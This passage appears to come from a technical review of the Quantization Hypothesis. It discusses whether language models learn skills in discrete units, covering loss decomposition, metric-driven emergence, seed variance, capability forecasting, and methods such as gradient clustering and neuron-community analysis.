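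They then applied POLCA to a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled the groups by the parts of speech of each token and the three tokens before it, then refined the labels by hand. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical label. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another of appositive noun phrases, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France". Groups like these showed sudden changes in projected loss at various points in training, while their total loss fell smoothly. When the researchers grouped the total loss curves instead, they found sudden changes only very early in training, and the only skill they could identify was continuing nouns that span several tokens.

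The polygenic explanation requires hidden drops like these. The skills are plausible, but they are mostly narrow grammatical patterns, and both models are tiny by current standards.

### Finding jumps or producing them

Decomposing a token's loss can create sudden changes that are absent from the loss itself. Suppose that the loss falls by 0.01 bits at every step for 200 steps, and that the parameters move in one direction for the first 100 steps and in another for the next 100. The projected loss in the first direction falls until step 100 and then stops falling, while the projected loss in the second direction is flat until step 100 and then starts to fall.

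Kangaslahti and colleagues located a breakthrough at the point where the slope of a curve changes most. Every curve has such a point, so even a gradual one counts as having a breakthrough. They called a group's breakthrough hidden if it came, on average, after step 1,000, when the total loss on the addition task had levelled off. Of the POLCA groups, 36 per cent had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on total loss.

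They also repeated the analysis with random directions, and only 3 per cent of groups had a hidden breakthrough, so splitting the loss and grouping the curves does not automatically produce late breakthroughs. However, random directions isolated carries nearly as well, and their best group was 90 per cent carries. Carries evidently affect the gradients in a way that is detectable in almost any direction. A group can therefore correspond to a real skill even if its curve is not evidence that the model learned the skill suddenly.

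Random directions are also an imperfect comparison. Each one mixes a huge number of other directions, so movement along it tends to look smooth for the same reason that total loss does: it averages over many separate changes. The high-curvature directions average over much less. Furthermore, training moves the parameters the same distance in a given direction for every token. If they suddenly move a long way, all tokens whose loss slopes the same way in that direction will change suddenly at the same time. Tokens with opposite slopes will change in opposite ways, which may be why the projected loss of the appositives mirrored that of similar noun phrases, such as items in a list. Simultaneous changes are therefore weaker evidence of a shared skill in projected loss than in total loss.

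A better control would be to apply POLCA, with its usual high-curvature directions, to a model that is known to learn gradually. Nam and colleagues' model would learn this way if a single parameter replaced the product of parameters for each skill. If POLCA found many late breakthroughs in that model, they would be artifacts of the method. Its results for language would be much more convincing if it found almost none there but correctly identified the breakthroughs in a model with known sudden changes.

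Researchers could also intervene on the model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that networks learn intermediate steps of a computation before the loss starts to fall, and that removing individual steps damages performance. Researchers could similarly undo the movement in a POLCA direction during an apparent breakthrough. If the model then failed at additions with carries but still solved other additions, that movement would be necessary for carrying. Undoing different fractions of the movement would show whether the ability disappears gradually or all at once.

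## Whether sudden gains are real: metrics and random seeds

Most claims of emergence rest on benchmark scores, and a score can jump while a model's predicted probabilities hardly change. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token. One model gives the right token a probability of 40 per cent and a wrong token 40.5 per cent. A slightly larger model gives them 41 and 40 per cent. If the model's answer is its most probable token, accuracy on the question goes from 0 to 1, but the loss falls by only 0.025 nats.

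A benchmark score is an average over many questions. Models may start answering different questions correctly at different sizes, which makes the score rise smoothly. But if the right answers are less likely than the leading wrong answers by similar margins, models start answering many questions correctly at about the same size, and the score jumps.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric explains many reported cases of emergence. In one of their examples, a multi-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, a five-token answer is right with probability $q^5$. As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, while the expected number of wrong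 tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

They tested this by having four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. Small test sets had added to the apparent sharpness. A model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. With more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

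They found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92 per cent of the abilities that an earlier analysis had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also made simple image networks seem to gain an ability suddenly by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

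Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did not claim that models never gain abilities abruptly, and they thought the Quantization Hypothesis deserved more study. Their argument means that many accuracy jumps no longer count as evidence for quanta, but it does not contradict the hypothesis, which concerns the loss and predicts that averages over many samples, such as edit distance, will be smooth. If the GPT-3 models learned single-digit products at one size and carrying at another, their edit distance could still improve smoothly. Four models are also too few to establish that a curve is smooth, particularly when the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

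Some jumps survive a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two benchmarks of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score improved markedly only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, as accuracy did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic among the tasks where jumps remain. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to detect emergence, which divides the total improvement by the typical improvement from one model to the next. Four models with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get a score of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the obvious jump.

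Continuous metrics such as probability can exaggerate jumps too, because probability depends exponentially on the loss. If the loss on a token falls by 2 bits with each increase in model size, from 10 bits to 0, the probability goes from 0.1 per cent to 0.4, 1.6, 6, 25 and 100 per cent. Three quarters of the gain comes in the last step. Anyone looking for quanta should therefore plot the loss itself.

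### What a smooth loss curve can hide

The loss can also mislead in the opposite direction, by falling steadily for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Suppose a multiple-choice question has the answers A, B, C and D. A model that spreads its probability evenly over about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats on the right letter. If it learns only that the answer will be one of the four letters, its loss drops to 1.4 nats. That is 87 per cent of the possible improvement, but the model can still only guess among the four. To remove the last 1.4 nats, it must tell right answers from wrong ones, which may take a new mechanism.

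Tracking the wrong answers as well can separate the two kinds of progress. The probabilities of right and wrong letters should rise together while a model learns the format, then diverge when it starts to learn the answers.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted the average log-probabilities that LaMDA models gave to right and wrong answers on three BIG-Bench tasks. The two averages rose together while accuracy was near chance, then separated at about the model size where accuracy improved. In a 2026 essay, Michaud interpreted these curves as a possible sign of a new mechanism, but had doubts about that interpretation.

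The doubts seem justified, because Wei and colleagues explain the joint rise differently. They describe the probabilities as normalised to add up to one over the listed answers. If so, learning to answer with a listed letter could not raise them. They attribute the rise to larger models making less extreme predictions. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a small model always gives one of them 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, but favours the right one only half the time. Its average loss is 2.3 nats on the right answers and also 2.3 nats on the wrong ones. A larger model that gives each answer 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 nats on both. Both log-probabilities have risen because the larger model is no longer overconfident, although it has learned neither the format nor the answers.

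This does not explain away the later split, since a model can favour right answers over wrong ones only if it can distinguish them. But the split could be gradual, and one of the three tasks had only 32 questions. On three other tasks, in which the models wrote out their answers, the loss also improved while accuracy was near zero, and the loss curve bent at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. That bend is much weaker evidence of discreteness than a sudden drop would be.

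### What repeated training runs could show

Scaling curves usually come from one training run per model size. Runs with different seeds can start from different parameters and see the data in a different order, so an apparent drop between two sizes may just be luck. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise, but it can hide discrete learning in the same way as averaging over tokens. In this invented example, a token's loss is 8 bits without a certain quantum and 2 bits with it, and researchers train ten models of each size:

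| Model size | If learning is discrete | If learning is gradual | Mean loss either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 runs at 8 bits, 1 at 2 bits | All runs near 7.4 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Medium | 5 runs at 8 bits, 5 at 2 bits | All runs near 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Large | 1 run at 8 bits, 9 at 2 bits | All runs near 2.6 bits | 2.6 bits |

If learning is discrete, the losses form two peaks that stay in place while the share of runs in each one changes, whereas gradual learning produces a single peak that moves. Losses between 2 and 8 bits in many fully trained models would count against a single indivisible unit for this token.

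Intermediate losses across random seeds would not count against quanta in general, because a token that depends on several quanta (a polygenic token) can also produce them. For example, if 60 quanta each lower the loss by 0.1 bits, and each run independently has a 50% chance of learning each one, the losses across runs form a single peak midway between the lowest and highest possible values, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 bits.

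In the 2026 essay, Michaud ran this kind of check on tokens where the loss had seemed to drop between the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models of the smaller size trained with other seeds had made partial progress on many of these tokens, and the amount of progress varied with the seed. On some tokens the drop still looked discrete.

Tokens chosen for the largest drops in loss between two single runs will include many on which the smaller model happened to do badly, so we should expect other seeds of the smaller model to do somewhat better on them. But if each token depended on one quantum, the luckier runs should have reached the larger model's loss instead of stopping partway. Their partial progress therefore suggests that these tokens depend on several quanta or that models learn them gradually.

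This randomness is easy to miss in benchmark results, because random differences on individual tokens mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, found that performance on downstream tasks was largely stable across seeds.

### Hundreds of seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained far more models, on four tasks:

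| Task | Seeds per setting | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 250 | Sequences of length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 |
| Addition | 200 | 40-digit numbers, after training on up to 35 digits |
| MMLU | 80 | Exam questions, after partly resetting and retraining a language model |
| Forming questions | 80 | Sentences that show which of two grammatical rules a model has learned |

In all four tasks, the runs in some settings fell into two groups, one mostly failing and the other mostly succeeding. The groups were also visible in the loss. For MMLU, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution ($p < 0.001$). The distribution of training loss across 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. Runs with similar training losses may therefore differ sharply in a particular ability.

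Researchers often keep the seed fixed when they vary model size, but Zhao and colleagues showed that chance still affects the comparison. The same seed produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes, so each size is effectively a new draw. The curve jumps if one draw comes from the failing group and the next from the successful group, and it looks smooth if both come from the same group. With 250 seeds to choose from, one can find good examples of either. On the counting task, performance jumped suddenly with size for seed 93 but rose almost in a straight line for seed 205.

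On the addition task, the share of successful runs grew fairly gradually with size, but success became possible abruptly, at three layers when depth varied and at two attention heads per layer when width varied. Only larger networks succeeded in most runs. So the scale at which a network will probably learn a skill may be considerably larger than the scale at which it first can.

These results support the idea that models either have a skill or lack it, but they are a problem for a strict learning order. If networks all learned quanta in the same order, those of the same size trained on the same data should have the same skills.

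### Why two peaks do not prove an indivisible unit

Two peaks can reflect the answer format rather than the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. In their MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, then retrained the models on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the mixture contained 10 per cent MMLU, some of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more, which is at least as good as guessing. The low-scoring models had not learned to give a valid answer, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence about whether knowledge of history or chemistry is discrete. These models had also kept most of their trained parameters, so they may have been reconnecting old skills rather than learning new ones.

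In the grammar task, models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent on such sentences, but some formed a lower peak at zero because they had learned the second rule and applied it consistently. Three-layer models instead formed a single peak at around 70 per cent, which fits poorly with the idea that networks do not settle in a half-learned state.

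A group of components that can work separately may also look like a single unit. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to complete a repeated string. All the models with at least 160 million parameters eventually learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. The larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability of the right token jumped from one snapshot to the next.

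Those snapshots are mostly 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the jump may not have been very sudden. Measuring probability instead of loss also makes it look sharper. The intervention is more informative. Baherwani and colleagues recorded which earlier tokens each attention head drew on after the jump, then imposed those patterns on the snapshot before it. This restored most of the ability, so the attention patterns were evidently what the earlier model lacked. But the pattern from one head was not enough, and the probability of the right token rose as they transplanted patterns from more heads, up to 16.

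Models also learned to solve different examples of the copying task at different times in the same training run. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for two examples overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent for random sets. Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for the Quantization Hypothesis, and suspect that models learn how to copy separately from when to copy. That is plausible, but "copying" would then be several quanta, and we could not tell how many from the jump on one example.

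Abilities can also disappear and come back. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models a few worked sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model got 81 per cent of these questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout training. The difference between the probabilities of right and wrong answers swung similarly, so a strict accuracy threshold was not the whole cause. A single extra training step made almost no difference, so the model was not changing erratically from one update to the next.

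Wen and colleagues suspect that circuits that do the arithmetic compete with simpler ones that continue the pattern, and that recent training data determine which win. If so, the model probably never forgot how to add. A string of ones and zeros can record that the model has both skills, but not which one prevails when they conflict. On questions designed so that two skills give different answers, a modest shift in their relative strength could move the score from one extreme to the other.

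### The weak quanta hypothesis

Michaud's 2026 essay proposes the weak quanta hypothesis as a fallback, in which the prediction task splits into many subtasks but models learn only some of them discretely. This keeps the decomposition in the original hypothesis's first claim but drops the assumption that every part is all-or-nothing. Smooth scaling laws are still possible under the weaker hypothesis, since even in the solvable parity model the exponent for training time did not depend on sudden learning.

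The weak version fits the seed results better, because learning looks discrete on some tokens but not on many others. It also rules out much less, since it allows gradual learning on any given token, and discrete learning on a token fits the original version too. To test it, researchers would have to predict which subtasks are learned discretely. A natural guess is that learning is abrupt where a partial solution is useless, as with parity or half of an induction circuit, and gradual where a slightly stronger association already helps. Researchers could sort tokens by this rule and then check whether only the tokens predicted to be learned abruptly show two peaks across seeds.

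### Forecasting an ability from its use frequency

The original hypothesis implies a way to predict when an ability will appear. In the simple model, a network with $N$ parameters learns a number of quanta proportional to $N$, and the rarest of them has a use frequency proportional to $N^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The size needed to learn a quantum with frequency $p$ is therefore

$$N \propto p^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$$

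With the Pythia value of 0.083 for $\alpha$, a skill that is ten times rarer needs a model about 8.4 times as large and ten times as much data. A forecaster could find the constant of proportionality from skills that existing models have acquired, estimate how frequent a new skill is, and calculate the scale at which it should appear.

A skill's frequency is how often it helps to predict the text. This is difficult to measure because a skill can seem relevant without helping. For example, a document may contain "17 + 25 = 42", but addition does not help to predict "42" if the number appeared a line earlier or if the model has memorised the sum. To count the cases in which the skill would help, one would need a model that already has it.

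Even a skill's exact frequency would not be enough to forecast when a model will learn it, because skills also differ in difficulty and prerequisites. If an ability requires several quanta, a forecast that leaves out a rare one would be too early. The relation between frequency and learning also covers only what models learn by predicting text, not what later training adds.

Chance also limits the forecast. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters have to predict both the probability that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will perform. A developer who can afford only one very large run could correctly estimate a 60 per cent chance of success and still not know whether the model will have the ability.

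Forecasters would then have to translate the loss into a benchmark score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined how this translation weakens the relationship with scale, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities of the listed answers to add up to one, that share fell to 40 per cent. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but accuracy was even less predictable.

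Accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose the model's probability for the right answer rises from 2 to 4 per cent, while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The loss on the right answer falls by one bit, but the model now gets the question wrong. A forecast based on how often the relevant skill is used would also have to account for whatever made the wrong answer more probable.

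Other forecasting methods don't use use frequencies. If an ability reliably appears once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value, one can extrapolate the loss to predict when it will appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* suggests tracking a fixed set of tasks during training to see whether a model is ahead of or behind the usual schedule. Both methods require that earlier models have acquired the ability, whereas use frequency could in principle forecast an ability that no model has yet shown. To test such forecasts directly, researchers could add a new skill to the training text at several known frequencies, predict the model size at which half of all runs will learn it, and train enough runs at each size to check.

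## Finding units by clustering gradients

To measure how often a model uses its quanta, researchers first need a list of them. Michaud and colleagues tried to compile one for a small language model with a method called quanta discovery from gradients (QDG). QDG groups tokens that the model seems to predict in the same way, and each group is a candidate quantum.

### How the method works

The gradient of the loss on a single token records, for every parameter, how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. If a model uses one mechanism to predict two tokens, changing the parameters in that mechanism should affect both losses in similar ways, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. If the model uses separate mechanisms, the gradients should hardly overlap. Similar gradients are thus a rough sign of a shared mechanism. QDG has five steps:

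1. Choose the tokens. Michaud and colleagues kept tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning that the model gave the right token a probability above 90 per cent. A model may have no mechanism for tokens it predicts badly, and they expected confident predictions to be more often monogenic. They dropped tokens that completed a three-token sequence found earlier in the text, because the model could predict these by copying.
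2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token. They left out the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back, which may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.
3. Normalise each gradient by dividing it by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. Compare every pair of tokens. The product of two normalised gradients, $c_{ij} = \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j$, is the cosine of the angle between them. The angular similarity is $1 - \arccos(c_{ij})/\pi$, which is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 for directions at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
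5. Group the tokens by spectral clustering. This algorithm treats the similarities as links of different strengths and looks for a division into a chosen number of groups with weak links between them.

In an invented example, a model has only three parameters:

| Token to predict | Gradient | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|
| "4" after items 1 to 3 of a list | (0.30, 0.40, 0) | (0.60, 0.80, 0) |
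| "8" after items 5 to 7 of a list | (0.08, 0.06, 0) | (0.80, 0.60, 0) |
| Comma after "Finally" | (0, 0.07, 0.24) | (0, 0.28, 0.96) |

The first gradient is five times as long as the second, but normalising removes that difference. Their cosine is 0.96, which gives an angular similarity of 0.91. The comma has a similarity of 0.57 with the "4" and 0.55 with the "8". If we ask for two groups, separating the comma from the numbers cuts links with a total strength of about 1.13, while any other split cuts at least 1.46, so the two numbers end up in the same group even though the right answers differ.

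Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to 10,000 tokens from The Pile and usually used 400 clusters when looking for examples. They used the smallest model in the Pythia suite, which has 19 million parameters after the exclusions. Comparing the gradients still took a few hours on a high-end GPU, because there were about 50 million pairs and each gradient was a list of 19 million numbers. Each list would have been about 340 times as long for the largest Pythia model they studied elsewhere in the paper, and using ten times as many tokens would have produced a hundred times as many pairs.

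### What the clusters contained

Many of the clusters were coherent, though not all. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, so the tokens to predict were different numbers. In another, it predicted line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires estimating the current line's length. Interpretability researchers have since traced this skill in detail in a much larger model. Most clusters were less abstract and consisted of predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues read through them and found that there was usually a coherent reason to predict that token, but they did not report how many clusters had one.

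QDG is biased towards producing single-token clusters. The gradient calculation starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers. If the correct next token in two different sentences is a comma, both calculations start by pushing the output towards a comma, which makes the gradients in earlier layers more similar even if the model made its two predictions in different ways. Leaving out the output parameters does not remove this effect.

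Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories, again with 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters. This time they accepted any token predicted with a loss below 1 bit, which means the model gave it a probability above one half. One cluster consisted of the word "time" after "Once upon a", which is how many of the stories begin. Others contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later" and quotation marks that open a character's speech. Another contained different nouns, such as "letter" and "wagon", that had appeared earlier in the story. This looks like a form of copying, which they had tried to exclude from the Pythia run.

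One reason for that exclusion was that QDG had trouble grouping copying examples in early experiments. This is awkward because the induction circuit behind copying is the best-studied candidate for a quantum. But the method may not be at fault if copying consists of several quanta, as Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest.

The clusters are not evidence that knowledge is discrete, because spectral clustering set to produce 400 groups will return 400 even from data that vary continuously. It also puts each token in exactly one group, although most tokens are probably polygenic if the hypothesis is right. Parameter decomposition avoids this restriction by dividing up the model's weights instead of the tokens.

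A stronger test would check whether the loss on all the tokens in a cluster drops at about the same time in training, including in runs with other seeds. Tokens that merely share an answer would be a useful comparison.

### Do cluster sizes follow the predicted power law?

If every token depends on one quantum and every cluster is a quantum, the size of the $k$-th largest cluster should be proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should then have a slope of $-(\alpha+1)$, or about −1.08 for the Pythia exponent of 0.083.

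Michaud and colleagues did not know how many clusters to use, so they tried many different numbers, plotted the cluster sizes for each, and measured the slope of the outline the curves formed together. Between the 100th and the 1,000th cluster, the slope was about −1.24. They estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2 and considered the result very roughly compatible with the theory.

That uncertainty is large compared with $\alpha$ itself. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.24, almost three times the predicted value. With that $\alpha$, halving the reducible loss would take about 18 times as many parameters, compared with about 4,200 times as many under the predicted value. For slopes within 0.2 of the measured one, the required increase ranges from about 5 times to more than 30 million times.

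The clusters in the fitted range are also very small. Even if the model had only 1,000 quanta, the predicted power law would assign about 12 of the 10,000 tokens to the hundredth quantum and about one to the thousandth. Chance strongly affects counts this small. The tokens were also not a random sample of text, because the filters had removed copying and all uncertain predictions. A cluster's size might therefore not reflect how often the model uses its quantum, even if the clustering were perfect.

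A slope close to −1 is also not very distinctive. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow Zipf's law, a power law with about this slope. In most QDG clusters, the tokens being predicted are all the same, so cluster sizes might well follow a similar law even if the clusters had no connection to the model's mechanisms. Grouping the same 10,000 tokens by the correct answer alone and measuring the slope of the group sizes would show how much the gradients add.

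Michaud and colleagues tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the right answer. They trained a network on 500 subtasks with $\alpha = 0.4$, then clustered the gradients on 10,000 samples it had solved. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones, but the measured slope was about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4.

The method thus made the slope too shallow by about 0.3. If the same bias affected the language-model result, the true slope would be about −1.54. The discrepancy with the predicted −1.08 would then grow from 0.16 to 0.46, which is more than twice the minimum uncertainty.

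The bias may be different for language, since a network with one hidden layer trained on equally difficult parity tasks is a poor model of a transformer. In a second check, Michaud and colleagues simulated the gradients. They gave each of 1,000 imaginary subtasks a random gradient and added noise to it for every token. The simulation looked most like the language-model results when the noise reduced the cosine similarity between two gradients from the same subtask to about 0.2. For true slopes between −0.8 and −1.5, the estimated slope rose and fell with the true one, but the errors were around 0.2.

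The clusters do vary widely in size, with a few large ones and many small ones. This fits the hypothesis's third claim, that use frequencies follow a power law, but it also fits Zipf's law and many other explanations. The test provides almost no support for the more specific prediction that the slope matches the scaling exponent.

### Clusters that contain several mechanisms

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how the same Pythia model internally makes the predictions in such clusters. They first extended QDG to 100,000 tokens. To keep the computation manageable, they used random projections to compress each gradient to 30,000 numbers and replaced spectral clustering with k-means, which compares each token with the centre of each group instead of with every other token. They also tried clustering tokens by the model's internal activity.

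For each cluster, they then looked for the circuit behind the predictions. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. By estimating how much removing each feature would change the probability of the correct token, they produced thousands of circuits automatically.

They examined two clusters in detail and found that each combined distinct mechanisms. One cluster, like the showcase cluster from 2023, involved incrementing numbers. Some features in its circuit turn a number into its successor in many contexts, while others are copying features that respond only to a particular number. For example, when "A3" has appeared earlier and "A" appears again, a copying feature retrieves the 3 and a successor feature turns it into a 4. Predicting a token can therefore depend on copying even if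 that token never appeared earlier in the text, and QDG's filter would not exclude such a token.

In the other cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One mechanism responds to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to an object between an earlier verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both mechanisms influence the output but remain partly separate.

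So a cluster can make sense to a human reader without being a single unit in the model. Two examples are too few to tell how common this is, and Marks and colleagues called evaluating their clusters and circuits an open problem. But if many clusters combine several mechanisms, cluster sizes are a poor measure of how often the model uses each unit, whatever slope the sizes follow.

### Replacing gradients with sensitivity

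A more basic problem with comparing gradients is that networks that compute exactly the same function can have different gradients. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has three inputs, incoming weights of 1, 0 and 0, and an outgoing weight of 1. Its inputs are 1, 1 and 1 on one token and 1, −1 and −1 on another. If the losses on both tokens are equally sensitive to the neuron's output, the gradients for its four weights are proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), which are at right angles. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one doesn't change the neuron's effect on any input, but it raises the cosine between the two gradients from 0 to 0.79. Attention heads allow a similar rescaling between two of their weight matrices.

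Partly for this reason, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compared inputs differently in *The Loss Kernel*. They randomly perturbed a trained network's parameters many times and recorded the loss on each input. If the losses on two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the inputs probably depend on the same parts of the network. For tiny perturbations equally likely in every direction, the correlation between the two losses would equal the cosine that QDG uses. But Adam and colleagues favoured perturbations that keep the average loss low, which limits movement in the directions the network is most sensitive to. This should make the result less dependent on arbitrary rescaling.

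A test of the method used a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two operations. Losses on different operations were almost uncorrelated, and the inputs formed two clear clusters. A small third cluster consisted of divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. Nobody had labelled these as a separate task, but it makes sense that a network would handle them differently.

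The method produced nested groups when applied to 10,000 images and a network that classifies them. Animals were mostly separate from objects, dogs formed a region within the animals, and fruit and vegetables fell between animals and objects. The broad divisions appeared early in training and the finer ones later. This structure looks more like a hierarchy than a flat list of separate quanta. Adam and colleagues stressed that the method reveals correlation rather than causation, and that the results depend on how far the perturbations are allowed to move the parameters from their trained values.

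*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a related measure to cluster 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, an even smaller language model than the one used for QDG. The researchers estimated how each attention head would respond if a given token appeared slightly more often in its context in the training data. This describes each token by one number per head instead of one per parameter. Their algorithm searched for groups of tokens with strong links among themselves and few to other tokens. It does not need the number of clusters in advance, but its other settings affect the result.

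They found 510 clusters, including one for line breaks in text of limited width, much like the QDG cluster. These clusters depended less on the predicted token alone. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into separate clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" formed a single cluster when they followed a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their tokens.

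About half of the clusters (259) matched a sparse autoencoder feature from the larger Pythia-70M, which suggests that the clusters are not just an artifact of one method. Gordon and colleagues cautioned against giving much weight to the exact figure, because several features can be active on a token that belongs to only one cluster.

The results fit less well with the idea that every token belongs to one unit. The algorithm first discards a dense central mass of tokens, then finds clusters around the edges. In the accompanying theory, the model's response to a token is a weighted sum of its responses to many patterns in the data, and a cluster forms where one pattern dominates. Monogenic tokens, which depend on a single unit, would then be a special case.

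The same clusters remained recognisable when Gordon and colleagues computed the responses in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358. If larger models have more quanta, we would expect more clusters. They suggested that the measurements are noisier in larger models, and that such models respond to more patterns at once, which blurs the clusters. The second explanation is compatible with the hypothesis, but it would mean that clustering tokens gets less useful as models grow. The cluster sizes also can't be used as a new frequency test without reweighting, because Gordon and colleagues took equal numbers of tokens from 13 kinds of text.

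### Testing the groups by removing neurons

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added the causal tests that QDG lacks. They grouped neurons instead of tokens. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, then used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups, called communities.

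They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community counted as necessary if switching it off clearly changed the prediction. It counted as sufficient if the prediction stayed nearly the same when they switched off all the other neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are important on a large share of all prompts.

One community of six neurons, spread over six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total, raises the probability that a word starting with a vowel follows "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", but without the six neurons it was "crucial". Other communities add numbers, close brackets or copy names from earlier in the text. Removing the neurons has the expected effect on new prompts, which is much better evidence of a reusable mechanism than similar gradients are.

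Even so, the communities account for only a small part of what the model does. For 10.3 per cent of prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. For 3.3 per cent, a single community passed in at least twelve layers. The largest class of communities completes common phrases, while those for retrieval and computation make up under 4 per cent. Shilov and colleagues noted that their method could have missed other groups, particularly because it examined only the last position in each prompt. The unexplained predictions may therefore still have compact units.

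A community can also be divisible, in that its skill weakens gradually as neurons are removed. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons barely changed the prediction, but removing two important ones changed it noticeably, and removing a third changed it much more, apparently because several neurons do overlapping work. In a community that copies names, by contrast, removing a single neuron was enough to disrupt the prediction. Neither result shows how the model learned these skills, since a network could acquire a skill abruptly and still spread it over several interchangeable neurons.

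Shilov and colleagues also faced the problem of choosing the number of groups. Their algorithm has a setting that determines whether it finds a few large communities or many small ones. No single value of this setting covered more than 5.7 per cent of prompts, and they reached 10.3 per cent only by pooling the results from six values. Some mechanisms evidently show up only at a coarse setting and others only at a fine one, so the number of units found in the model still depends on the setting the investigator chooses.

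## Other ways to split a model into units

To test the hypothesis on a language model, researchers need more than groups that look sensible. If a quantum is a fact about what a network learned, the same quantum should appear when the network is retrained with another seed, and in a larger model. Removing it should damage the predictions that depend on it without affecting the others. Researchers should also get the same list of quanta when they rerun the method or allow it more units.

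"The same" has to refer to what a unit does, because two networks can compute the same thing with different weights. A list that met all these conditions still wouldn't show whether the model learned each unit suddenly, but researchers have to identify a unit before they can check how a model learned it.

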